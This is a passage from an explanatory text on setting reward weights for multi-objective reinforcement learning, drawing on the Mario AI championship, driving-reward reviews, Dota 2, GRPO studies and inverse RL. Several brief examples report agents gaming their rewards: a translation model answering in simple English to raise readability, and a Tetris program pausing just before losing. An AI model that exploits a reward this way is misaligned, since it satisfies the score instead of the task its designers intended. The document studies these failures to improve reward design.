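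Claessens's experiments suggest that this is harder than it sounds. In one version, the program went after nearby enemies that it could kill by jumping on them, unless the time needed would cost more points than the kill would earn. In the other, it simply headed for the highest platform on the right. These were the results on the easiest levels:

| Program's target | Cells covered | Levels finished | Enemies killed | Average score |
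|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest platform on the right | 230.2 | 42.8% | 29.8% | 6,683 |
| Nearby enemies, when worth the time | 144.4 | 9.4% | 20.7% | 4,625 |

The program that hunted enemies killed a smaller share of them, because it died sooner and met fewer. Its rule compared the points for a kill with the points for the time, but left out the chance of losing the rest of the level. The lost distance accounts for about two thirds of the drop in score. Claessens did not change the weights, so this is not a direct test of Karakovskiy's prediction. A program better at fighting might have gained from the same rule. Still, a designer can't assume that raising the value of a kill will make the agent kill more.

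### The 2009 result under the later weights

The next table applies the later weights to the Milan results. We calculated these scores ourselves, using only the items that the organisers reported.

| Item | Baumgarten | Lawford |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 46,564.8 | 46,564.8 |
| Finishing 40 levels | 40,960 | 40,960 |
| Time left | 39,024 | 38,728 |
| Kills, without extra points for method | 15,666 | 17,682 |
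| Mario's condition | 2,432 | 2,208 |
| Total | 144,646.8 | 146,142.8 |

Lawford now leads by 1496 points, about 1% of either total. The 48 extra kills are worth 2016 points, while Baumgarten gains 296 for time and 224 for condition. With the other weights unchanged, Baumgarten would win only if a kill were worth less than about 10.8 points, roughly a quarter of its actual value. This order is therefore much less sensitive to the weights than the order of runs A and B, which changed when the value of a coin dropped from 16 points to 15.

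The missing items make the ranking more doubtful than the choice of weights does. The organisers did not report coins, and Baumgarten's program would be ahead if it had collected 94 more than Lawford's over the 40 levels (between two and three per level). Collecting 24 more fire flowers would also put it ahead. The way each program killed enemies could also change the order. If Baumgarten's killed every enemy by jumping and Lawford's killed every enemy with fireballs, Baumgarten's would gain 2792 more points than Lawford's. These same items could equally widen Lawford's lead.

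The meaning of the last column of the Milan results is also uncertain, because Karakovskiy and Togelius define "mode" in two ways. The calculation treats it as Mario's condition at the end of each level, added up over all 40 levels. This fits the results, since the highest possible total is 80 and the programs have 76 and 69. If the column measures something else, Lawford leads by 1720 before any points for condition. Either program could earn up to 2560 of those points, which alone would be enough to reverse the order.

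Other people have used the same software with different weights. *Constant Field Values*, a documentation page for a version from a Charles University course, lists 800 points for finishing, 20 for a coin and no base points for a kill. It keeps the extra points for how an enemy is killed, along with the old values for time and condition. The published figures do not show which program would have won in Milan under those weights. If both programs killed only by jumping, Lawford's 48 extra kills would be worth 576 points against Baumgarten's 520 for time and condition. If both used only fireballs, the kills would be worth 192 and Baumgarten would win.

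The recalculation shows only which of two existing sets of runs ranks higher under each rule, not that Lawford deserved to win in 2009. Both entrants knew that distance came first, and Claessens notes that all the programs that year only tried to survive and reach the end. If coins and kills had earned points, the entrants might have written different programs. The 2010 winner, REALM, is an example of how closely entrants followed the rules. Its developers, Slawomir Bojarski and Clare Bates Congdon, used a training score that combined distance, finishing, Mario's condition, time left and death. According to the TU Berlin wiki, they fitted this score to the competition.

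### Similar scores with different numbers of finished levels

A weighted score can also hide differences in the objective that matters most. Baldominos and colleagues trained Mario players under the rules of the learning track, using a genetic algorithm, which produces each new generation of candidate solutions by combining the better ones and making random changes. Each candidate was a fixed sequence of up to 3,000 actions, which the program played regardless of the state of the game.

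In the first experiments, run on one level, the team tried 180 combinations of settings, half with a population of 20 and half with 50. Each combination had 10,000 games of training.

| Population | Average score | Highest score | Completed games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5,513 | 8,773 | 61,921 |
| 50 | 5,622 | 8,551 | 89,842 |

The average scores differ by 2%, which Baldominos and colleagues call insignificant, but the larger population completed 45% more games. A designer who looked only at scores might choose the smaller population for its higher maximum score, even if the main aim was to finish games.

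The weights explain much of this. Each population size had 900,000 games, and agents completed about 6.9% of them with the smaller population and 10.0% with the larger. If the average covers all those games, the finishing bonus from the extra completions raises it by only about 32 points. A few more coins or a little more distance per game with the smaller population could cancel that out.

The pattern is clearer in the experiments where the program could change its action at every game tick. The smaller population completed 4,796 games and the larger one completed none, yet the larger one's average score was only 3% lower (4,770 versus 4,918).

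Baldominos and colleagues then improved the algorithm with knowledge of the game, for example by changing the actions just before Mario's death rather than random ones. Their best players averaged 12,059 points over six levels, and the team concluded that they had outperformed the 2010 winner, which averaged 9,003 points per level. That comparison is weak because the 2010 winner played five levels and the team chose its own six. With these weights, a level with more coins, enemies and hidden blocks offers more points to a player of the same skill.

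## Setting the weights by hand

The earlier examples borrowed the championship's weights, but a designer starting a new project usually has to choose new ones. Much of the work can happen on paper, because people find it hard to put a number on a run but often easy to say which of two runs is better. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, use such comparisons to check a reward that someone has already written. The same comparisons can also set the weights of a new one:

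1. Fix the unit and the range of each objective.
2. Pick one objective as the currency, and say in words what one unit of each other objective is worth in it.
3. Compare pairs of runs, real or imagined, and keep only the confident judgements.
4. Write each judgement as an inequality between the two runs' totals.
5. Find the weights that satisfy all the inequalities at once.
6. Vary the weights within that set and see which rankings change.

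For driving, Knox and colleagues suggest money as the common unit. Some official calculations put a price even on deaths, and the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. In Mario, the common unit can be time left.

### Three judgements about runs A, B and C

Let one unit of time have a weight of 1, a coin a weight of $c$ and a kill a weight of $k$. The ranges are the limits used earlier: 200 time units, 100 coins and 50 kills. The designer first tries $c = 1.5$ and $k = 4$, then makes three judgements.

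C is better than A. Both runs finished, so the finishing weight cancels out, which leaves $90 + 12c + 20k > 150 + 5c + 2k$, or

$7c + 18k > 60$.

A is better than B, which gives

$35c + 4k < 90$.

These two judgements leave a lot of room, since a kill could still be worth anything from about 2.4 to 22.5 time units. Real runs differ on everything at once, so it helps to imagine a pair that differs on only two objectives. Suppose two runs finish with the same time left, but one has 10 more coins and the other has 3 more kills. The designer prefers the coins, so

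$10c > 3k$.

On a graph of $c$ against $k$, the weights that satisfy all three inequalities form a triangle.

| Corner | Value of a coin, $c$ | Value of a kill, $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| C and A tie, 10 coins equal 3 kills | 0.90 | 2.99 |
| A and B tie, 10 coins equal 3 kills | 1.86 | 6.21 |
| C and A tie, A and B tie | 2.29 | 2.44 |

The first attempt's weights, 1.5 and 4, lie inside. The championship's weights convert to 2 and 5.25 in these units and lie just outside, because they score B one time unit higher than A.

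The corners also show which other rankings hold throughout the triangle. The gap between two runs' totals changes linearly with the weights, so a run that beats another at all three corners beats it everywhere in the triangle. At every corner, A beats F and F beats E. Only the order of B and F depends on the weights chosen within the triangle, because F leads at the first corner in the table and B leads at the other two. If that order matters, the designer can compare B with F directly and add a fourth inequality.

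Sometimes no weights satisfy every judgement, for example when a designer ranks F above both A and B. The designer then has to withdraw a judgement or choose another kind of rule.

### Using a gamble to set the finishing weight

A finishing weight of 700 puts every finished run above every unfinished one for any weights in the triangle. With coins at 1.5 and kills at 4, the totals are 888 for C, 865.5 for A, 844 for B, 841 for F, 820 for E and 322.5 for D.

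A finishing weight of 7,000 would rank the runs in the same order, so we cannot choose between the two weights by comparing finished runs. But an agent in training maximises an average over uncertain outcomes, so the size of the weight matters. Knox and colleagues test the size of a reward's weights by comparing a sure outcome with a gamble. In one of their examples, a game agent can finish a level now or look for more points and risk running out of time.

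Suppose Mario is about to finish with run A's score. He could turn back for 20 more coins, which would take 20 time units. If he succeeds, his total rises by 10, from 865.5 to 875.5. If the clock runs out after he has the coins, he gets only 45.5. The average total favours turning back if the chance of failure is below

$\dfrac{875.5 - 865.5}{875.5 - 45.5} \approx 1.2\%$.

A designer who would accept only a 0.1% risk for those coins needs a finishing weight of 9,870. Asking how much risk the designer would accept therefore gives a much more definite answer than asking how important finishing is.

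### Units and ranges

With these weights, one kill counts as much as four units of time, but whether kills matter more than time also depends on how much each can vary.

| Objective | Weight per unit | Weight when the full range counts as 1 | Weight when the range across A, B and C counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | 200 | 90 |
| Coins | 1.5 | 150 | 52.5 |
| Kills | 4 | 200 | 72 |

All three columns rank the runs identically if the scores are in the matching units. Kills have the largest weight in the first column, the same weight as time in the second, and a smaller weight than time in the third. The weights depend on the units used for each score. For example, MO-Gymnasium gives a reward of 100 per coin, so a coin worth 1.5 time units needs a weight of 0.015 there.

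Normalisation converts scores to a common range, such as 0 to 1. This makes weights easier to compare, but the effect of each weight then depends on the original score's range. In a level with 300 coins, dividing the coin count by 300 and keeping the weight of 150 would cut the value of a coin from 1.5 to 0.5. That is right if the designer cares about the share of coins collected, but not if each coin should have a fixed value.

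Normalising by the best and worst runs seen so far is riskier than using fixed limits, because a new run can reverse the ranking of two earlier ones. If A, B and C are scored from 0 to 1 on time, coins and kills, with equal weights, B beats A by 1.22 to 1. If another run then finishes with 100 coins, and its time and kills lie within the existing ranges, B's 40 coins score only 0.37 instead of 1. B's total drops to 0.59, below A's, although neither run has changed.

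### Trial and error

Most designers train an agent, watch it and adjust the weights. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and examined 10 of them closely. The eight teams that described how they had designed their reward had all used trial and error.

The review applied eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four in the table has a fault, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

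| Check | Finding in the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a way of driving as well as for results? | 13 of 19 clearly did |
| Does it rank runs as people would? | 7 of 9 preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Does it tolerate too much risk? | All 9 tolerated more crashes than a drunk teenager has |
| Can the agent exploit a loophole? | No disastrous case, but one agent stuck to the middle of the track |
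| Is an important outcome missing? | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | No count; collision and repair costs can overlap |
| Did the team tune it by trial and error? | All 8 that answered had |
| Is the description of the task incomplete? | 9 of 10 papers left something out |

The preference check compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Like run D under the championship weights, the crashed car scored higher in most cases because the penalty for failure was too small. The risk check then calculated how many kilometres per crash would make driving score the same as staying parked. Even under the strictest reward, driving scored higher than staying parked for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the team's estimate for drunk US drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine rewards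 was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

One argument for small penalties is that an agent that drives badly may respond to a large crash penalty by staying still, and so never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but answer that the designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value during training. The designer can then decide how bad a crash is without lowering the final penalty to help an untrained agent learn.

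Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. The team then gave 30 people with experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour to train an agent on a small task called Hungry-Thirsty.

The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It has 200 steps and should avoid being hungry for as many of them as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants had only four reward numbers to choose, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

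Even so, 53% submitted a reward that failed to express the task in at least one layout of the grid. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were valid, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners. A designer who watched only the easy layout would have missed many of the faults.

One participant made the usual mistake of rating each situation on its own. They gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Under this reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks sensible. Drinking gives about 0.3 a step, while a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 a step. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants rated situations this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over a run. Comparing whole runs avoids the mistake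 because the designer sees the totals.

Trial and error can also fit the reward to the learning algorithm instead of the task. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards with two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.8, and ranked them for each discount factor by how well the agents did the task. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This measure is somewhat harsh because it ignores which algorithm the participant had chosen, and the whole study used one small task. Still, the results show why an agent's poor behaviour is weak evidence that a particular weight is wrong.

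An agent that performs acceptably is weak evidence that the weights are right. Hayes and colleagues describe two studies of a wet clutch, a machine part that should engage quickly and smoothly. The first study used one combined reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions and settings, some of which produced better policies than the first study reported.

### Measuring agreement with a person's ranking

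A designer can measure how well a set of weights fits someone's judgements without training an agent. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, call their measure the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It counts the pairs of runs that the person and the reward rank the same way, $P$, and the pairs that they rank in opposite ways, $Q$. Without ties, the coefficient is

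$\dfrac{P - Q}{P + Q}$,

which is 1 for full agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. (Ties make the denominator larger.)

Suppose the designer's order is C, A, B, F, E, D. The championship weights give D, C, B, A, F, E, which reverses all five pairs that include D, as well as the pair A and B. Of the 15 pairs, 9 agree and 6 do not, so the coefficient is 0.20. Raising the finishing weight until every finished run scores higher than D leaves only A and B reversed, and the coefficient rises to 0.87. The coefficient counts all reversed pairs equally, so a designer who feels strongly about one pair should check it separately.

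Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who chose between pairs of rewards for the Hungry-Thirsty task. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when a plot of the rankings was added. Coefficients from 12 runs correlated closely with those from 1,200 in this task, which suggests that a dozen well-chosen runs can be enough to estimate the coefficient.

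Picking the better of two finished rewards is easier than setting weights from scratch. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore asked another 11 practitioners to set all eight weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The standard weights for this game differ so much in size that equal weights do not work. Everyone saw 15 pairs of video clips with an expert's preferences, and could check the total that their weights gave each clip. Six of them also saw the coefficient.

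Agents trained on the rewards of those six landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The 20% average had a standard error of 20 percentage points, so roughly one of the five rewards worked nearly every time and the other four hardly ever did. People changed their weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it, so it did not save much work either.

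Language models can now do some of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward as computer code, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the code after seeing the results. In one round on a button-pressing task, eight candidate rewards led to success rates from 0 to 89%. Further rounds helped less and less, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. Of 30 refinements tested on such systems, only four clearly helped. Automation makes the guessing faster, but people still have to judge the runs because high scores don't guarantee the intended behaviour. On tasks with a simulated humanoid, raters judged all nine of the highest-scoring policies unnatural.

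### The Dota 2 reward table

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019, is a well-known example of a system trained with many hand-set reward weights. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight, and the team that destroys the other's main building wins. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives the full reward table, which includes the following entries.

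| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that died |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero that made the kill |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero that gained it |

With these weights, a death subtracts as much reward as 167 units of gold add. A win gives the team a total reward of 25, enough to offset 25 deaths or match about 4,170 units of gold.

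The table's −0.6 for killing an enemy can make kills look bad when read alone. But a kill also brings gold and experience, which earn their own rewards, and the −0.6 only reduces a total that would otherwise be too high. The championship's mushrooms also earned points twice, but without a correction.

Berner and colleagues multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because heroes grow stronger and late events would otherwise dominate the learning. The exchange rates between winning and the other rewards therefore change throughout the game. A barracks is worth more than a win at the start, but after 30 minutes it is worth only 1.3 to each hero, while a win is still worth 5. By then a win offsets about 116 deaths instead of 25.

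The team wrote this table at the start of the project, using its members' knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later. Its success does not show that a death should count as much as 167 units of gold, because the aim was to win and the other rewards were there to help the agent learn. In a smaller experiment with a reward only for winning or losing, the agent still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, but needed far more practice. But in Mario, a designer may want coins and kills for their own sake, and then weighting them wrongly makes the goal itself wrong.

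*Gym-μRTS* (2021) used a similar table for a simpler strategy game, with 10 points for a win, 4 for each combat unit produced and 1 for each resource harvested, so three combat units outweigh a win. The team picked the numbers by hand with very little tuning, and avoided a very large reward for winning because large rewards seemed to make learning worse. Their evidence was anecdotal, but it is a reason for caution about a finishing weight like 9,870.

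### Why a larger weight may not bring more

Hayes and colleagues point out that doubling the reward for a power plant's output need not double the output. The six Mario runs show why. Finishing stays at 700 and each coin at 1.5, and we assume the agent can produce only these runs. If a kill is worth 2.5, the best run is A, which has 2 kills. At 3, it is C, which has 20. C is still best at 26, but at 27 the best run is D, which has 45 kills and never finishes. Changing a weight can only change which of the possible runs is best, so raising it may have no effect over a wide range and then a large effect after a small further increase.

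Some rewards influence an agent's learning more than their weights suggest. Two recent studies show this for language models trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm adds up each answer's rewards. It then subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the totals vary. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages an answer.

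Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that the reward with the larger spread dominates the advantage. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is

$\sigma_i / \sigma$,

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ is that of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. Training then mostly follows the reward that varies more, even with equal weights.

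In one experiment, the team trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more. After ordinary GRPO training, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in simple English.

The remedy is to divide each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them. With two uncorrelated rewards, each then has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. The Llama model's readability rose only to 0.69, but its accuracy also rose slightly, to 0.66. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the Llama model's translations to the untrained model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary GRPO. The remedy also worked on a simple choice task with no language model, where the three rewards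 had very different amounts of noise.

This kind of normalisation gives each reward a similar influence, but it overrides the exchange rates the designer chose. Suppose that in one batch of Mario runs the standard deviation is 5 for coins and 30 for time. With equal weights after normalisation, a coin counts as much as six time units. If the standard deviations later become 10 and 20, a coin counts as much as two. A designer who wants a coin to count as much as 1.5 time units would have to change the weights to restore that rate, which would make the rewards' influence unequal again.

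Normalisation also doesn't help when one objective is much easier than another. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems correctly in no more than 4,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes). Their method also normalises each reward separately, because ordinary GRPO can give the same advantage to an answer that satisfies one objective and an answer that satisfies two. But brevity was easier to learn than correctness, and with both methods a small model learned within about 100 training steps to keep its answers short, while its accuracy at first fell.

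Lowering the weight on length had surprisingly little effect. Liu and colleagues trained a larger model with the correctness weight fixed at 1 and the length weight at 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

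Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. Combined with separate normalisation, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before any of this training, the model's accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of its answers were overlong. The effect of the weights also became more predictable, since lowering the length weight now steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

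In Mario, the equivalent would be to reward coins and kills only in runs that reach the flag. Run D would then score nothing, whatever the weights. But as with constraints, an untrained agent would get almost no reward for coins or kills. Neither study trained a game-playing agent, so it is uncertain how well either remedy would work in a platform game.

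## Learning the weights from recorded play, comparisons or search

A designer who struggles to decide how much reward a coin should give may still be able to play the level well, say which of two runs is better, or recognise a successful agent. A program can estimate weights from the designer's play, comparisons or judgements of success, but none of these fully determines how to trade off the goals.

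### Murphy's program

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes one of the simplest ways to learn from recorded play. The paper was written for a joke conference, but its program works. The Nintendo Entertainment System, the console that ran the original game, has 2,048 bytes of general working memory. One byte holds Mario's lives, another the world he is in and another the level. The program isn't told which byte is which. It records all of them while a person plays, and treats increases in certain bytes as signs that the player is winning.

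A single byte is rarely enough to track progress. Level 2-1 follows level 1-4, so the level number drops from 4 to 1 even though the player has advanced. A lexicographic order solves this by comparing world numbers first. The invented snapshots below show how the program finds such an order.

| Snapshot | World | Level | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 80 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 60 |
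| 4 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

The program starts with an empty list and adds one byte at a time. A byte qualifies if it never falls and rises at least once between consecutive snapshots that tie on every byte already in the list. Position falls from 80 to 5 and level falls from 4 to 1, so world comes first. The first three snapshots tie on world, and the level never falls among them, so level comes second. Only snapshots 2 and 3 tie on both world and level, and position rises between them, so position comes third. A person would also describe progress through the game in this order.

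Many orders fit the recording because there are 2,048 bytes to choose from, and the program picks at random whenever several bytes qualify. Murphy therefore collected many orders. Some had to hold for the whole recording, some for a tenth of it, and others only for widely spaced frames, because a player sometimes steps back to get around an obstacle.

The program then weights each order by how far it rose during the recording. It lists every distinct value the order took, from lowest to highest, and finds how far up the list the order started and ended. An order that starts a tenth of the way up and ends nine tenths of the way up gets a weight of 0.8, and one that ends lower than it started gets 0. An early version had a bug that gave credit to orders that were high at the start, even if they fell afterwards. Fixing it helped far more than the six or so weekends Murphy had spent improving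 the search to get past one spot in level 1-2.

The program plays by trying out sequences of button presses in an emulator, which can return to any earlier moment. It builds them mostly from ten-frame pieces of the human's play. It keeps 40 possible continuations, each 50 to 800 frames long, and commits to ten frames at a time, choosing those that lead to the largest weighted rise in the orders. Sixteen seconds of play took about an hour to compute.

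For Super Mario Bros., the program learned from 4,000 frames of play, a little over a minute. It finished level 1-1 every time, and the final version finished 1-2 in each of about three attempts. In 1-3 it made some progress but lost too many lives. It also exploited a bug that lets Mario stomp on an enemy above him while he is moving downwards.

The program's mistakes show what was missing from the recording. In level 1-2, a ledge with four coins ends in a wall. Earlier versions took the coins, which raise the score, and then stayed there until time ran out, because leaving meant going backwards. With the corrected weights, Mario took the coins and came back down, but then jumped into the first pit in 1-3. According to Murphy, this happened because dying set Mario back by only one screen and the orders did not include lives. A byte can enter an order only if it rises at some point in the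 recording, so if the player never gains a life, the program is not rewarded for keeping lives.

The program did much worse at Tetris. Placing a piece earns a few points, so the program probably counted any placement as progress. It stacked pieces in a way that Murphy calls "worse than random", completed no lines, and paused the game just before losing. In a karate game, it could not pursue the aim of reducing the opponent's health because it only tracks bytes that go up. Mario's clock poses the same problem, because it counts down and a player who hurries is trying to keep it high.

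The weights therefore measure how consistently a value rose during play, not how much the player wanted it to rise. A frame counter would get a high weight because it always rises, even though raising it achieves nothing in the game. At one stage of development, the program sometimes ended up pressing no buttons, because internal counters kept rising while Mario stood still.

### Why one recording fits many weightings

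Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain recorded behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the reward is a weighted sum of measured quantities. The method looks for weights whose best policy would match the expert's average for each quantity. Many sets of weights usually pass this test, and setting all the weights to zero always does, because every policy is then equally good.

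Suppose the designer records run A and could have produced any of the other five runs instead. As before, a unit of time is worth 1, a coin $c$ and a kill $k$, none of them negative. A is the best finished run whenever

$35c + 4k < 90$ and $7c + 18k < 60$.

The first inequality puts A above B, and the second puts A above C. Coins and kills could both be worth 0, 1 or 2 time units. The recording also doesn't show that the designer values finishing, because with coins and kills worth 1 each and no reward for finishing, A still scores 157 and D scores 140.

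More recordings help only if they contain different trade-offs. If a player fetches a coin that takes one time unit to reach and leaves another that takes three, a coin is worth between one and three time units to that player. More recordings of the same two choices would not narrow the range. The inference also assumes that the player saw the second coin and could have reached it, since the recording looks the same whether the player did not want the coin or could not make the jump.

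The maximum-entropy method is a common way to choose among the weights that fit. It treats the player as imperfect and gives a run $\xi$ the probability

$P(\xi \mid w) = \dfrac{e^{w \cdot \phi(\xi)}}{Z(w)}$,

where $\phi(\xi)$ lists the amounts collected in the run, $w$ lists the weights, and $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities of all possible runs add up to 1. Fitting raises the weight of anything the player collected more of than the model predicts, and lowers the weight of anything the player collected less of. The size of the weights now matters too. Multiplying them all by ten keeps the same best run but describes a player who makes far fewer mistakes.

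The method returns weights even when a weighted sum is the wrong kind of rule. For example, no weights make run F the best run. If the designer recorded only F, the fitted model would still match its time, coins and kills on average by spreading its predictions over the other finished runs.

Recordings may also come from players who want different things. One set of weights fitted to both a speedrunner and a coin collector would fall between their preferences and might match no actual player. Shah and colleagues tried to separate such players in a small simulated grid with grass, rocks and water. Ten runs came from an expert who preferred grass and ten from one who preferred rocks, and neither could enter the water. The method received all 20 runs shuffled and unlabeled. It alternates between estimating which type of expert produced each run and adjusting each type's weights. It also marks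 an unvisited cell as forbidden if doing so makes the recorded runs sufficiently more probable.

Shah and colleagues' method recovered both experts' main preferences. Its error in identifying forbidden cells was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods that assume all experts want the same thing. But separating the experts explains little of this improvement. When Shah and colleagues ran the method 50 times with only one type of expert, the average error was 0.0267, against 0.0233 with two types, and this difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

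The method also marked some ordinary cells as forbidden just because no expert had visited them. In Mario, it might mark a hidden bonus room as forbidden because none of the recorded players found it. The user also has to set the number of player types in advance.

### Learning from comparisons

Comparing two runs is easier than producing a good one, and it lets the designer judge runs that no human would play. Setting weights by hand turned confident judgements into strict inequalities. The standard statistical model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, also allows for doubt and mistakes:

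$P(A \succ B) = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A) - u(B))/s}}$

Here $u$ is the weighted sum, and $s$ sets how large a gap the person notices. If the totals are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either run. If A's total is higher by $s$, the person has a 73% chance of choosing A.

Take the championship weights in time units, with a coin at 2 and a kill at 5.25, and let $s$ be 20. A has 35 fewer coins and 4 fewer kills than B, and under these weights it trails B by one time unit, as before. The model therefore gives A a 48.8% chance of being chosen. The designer then chooses A. Each weight moves in proportion to the error in the prediction, here 0.512, and to the difference between the runs on that objective. With a step size of 0.1 and the time weight fixed at 1, the new weights are

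$c = 2 - 0.1 \times 0.512 \times 35/20 \approx 1.91$

$k = 5.25 - 0.1 \times 0.512 \times 4/20 \approx 5.24$.

A now leads by about 2.2, and its predicted chance rises to 52.7%.

The coin weight moved almost nine times as far as the kill weight only because the runs differ by 35 coins and 4 kills. The designer never said coins were overvalued. Leaving coins at 2 and cutting kills to 4.9 would also have put A ahead. Repeating the update on this pair would keep lowering both weights, and the coin weight would eventually turn negative. To learn which weight was wrong, the program needs a different pair, such as the earlier one that differed only in coins and kills.

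Disagreement between people is harder to interpret. If 70 of 100 players choose A over B, the best-fitting advantage for A is about 17 time units. The same split could come from 100 players who all slightly prefer A, or from 70 who strongly prefer A and 30 who strongly prefer B. Choices on one pair are not enough to distinguish these cases, and a single set of weights would suit the divided group badly.

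Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extended the model to several objectives, but their method learns the reward for each objective, not the weights. The teacher receives two short stretches of play with a set of weights, and says which stretch is better under those weights. The program learns the reward vector from many such answers. The method could help a designer who can't write down a formula for an objective such as passenger comfort. A Mario designer can already count coins and kills but lacks the weights, which this method takes as given.

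The teacher was also a program. For each pair, it added up the true rewards using the given weights and always picked the higher total. It did this for 300 pairs under 10 sets of weights in each round of questions. Mu and colleagues compared the resulting agents with agents that had learned from the true rewards, training both with Yang and colleagues' algorithm. They report expected utility, which is the average weighted score over random weights, and hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores the agent's policies dominate.

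| Task | Expected utility, against true rewards | Hypervolume, against true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Similar | No clear verdict |
| Fruit Tree (six nutrients) | Similar | Higher |
| Resource Gathering (gold, gems, danger) | Close to the best possible | Less favourable |
| Energy storage | Higher | Similar |
| Motorway driving | Higher | Higher |

Agents could do better with the learned rewards than with the true ones, which is surprising because the teacher's answers came from the true ones. Mu and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards were easier to train on. In the driving task, agents with the true rewards improved, got much worse and then slowly recovered, while agents with the learned rewards stayed stable. These experiments don't test whether people can answer the questions. A person would have to judge two clips as if time counted for 70% and coins for 30%,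 and someone who can do that reliably probably has little trouble choosing weights.

### Evolving the weights to win

Search tries many sets of weights, trains an agent on each and keeps those whose agents succeed, so it needs no recordings or comparisons. The best-known example in games is *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018; published in *Science* in 2019). Its agents played capture the flag in a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag home, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

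A win is a poor training signal because it arrives once per game, after 4,500 actions. The game's scoreboard offers more frequent rewards:

| Event | Points on the scoreboard |
|---|---|
| Capturing the flag | 6 |
| A teammate capturing the flag | 5 |
| Tagging an opponent who has the flag | 2 |
| Tagging another opponent | 1 |
| Picking up the flag | 1 |
| Returning the flag | 1 |
| Seven other events, such as an opponent capturing the flag | 0 |

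Jaderberg and colleagues let each agent have its own weights for these 13 events. The process worked on two levels:

1. The team gave 30 agents random starting weights between 0.1 and 10 in size. It fixed the signs by hand, so that being tagged, for example, started as a penalty.
2. The agents played with and against each other, and each used reinforcement learning to increase its own weighted reward.
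3. From time to time, the system compared two agents by their estimated chance of winning, with 70% as the threshold for replacement. A losing agent copied the better agent's policy, weights and training settings.
4. Each copied weight or setting then had a 5% chance of changing by 20% up or down. The agent played 1,000 games before it could change again.

Each agent trained for about 450,000 games. Agents that received a reward only for winning learned nothing. Agents trained on the scoreboard's points improved but levelled off below the skill of strong human players. Agents with evolved weights played well above that level. A pair of these agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. After twelve hours of practice, two professional game testers won only a quarter of their games.

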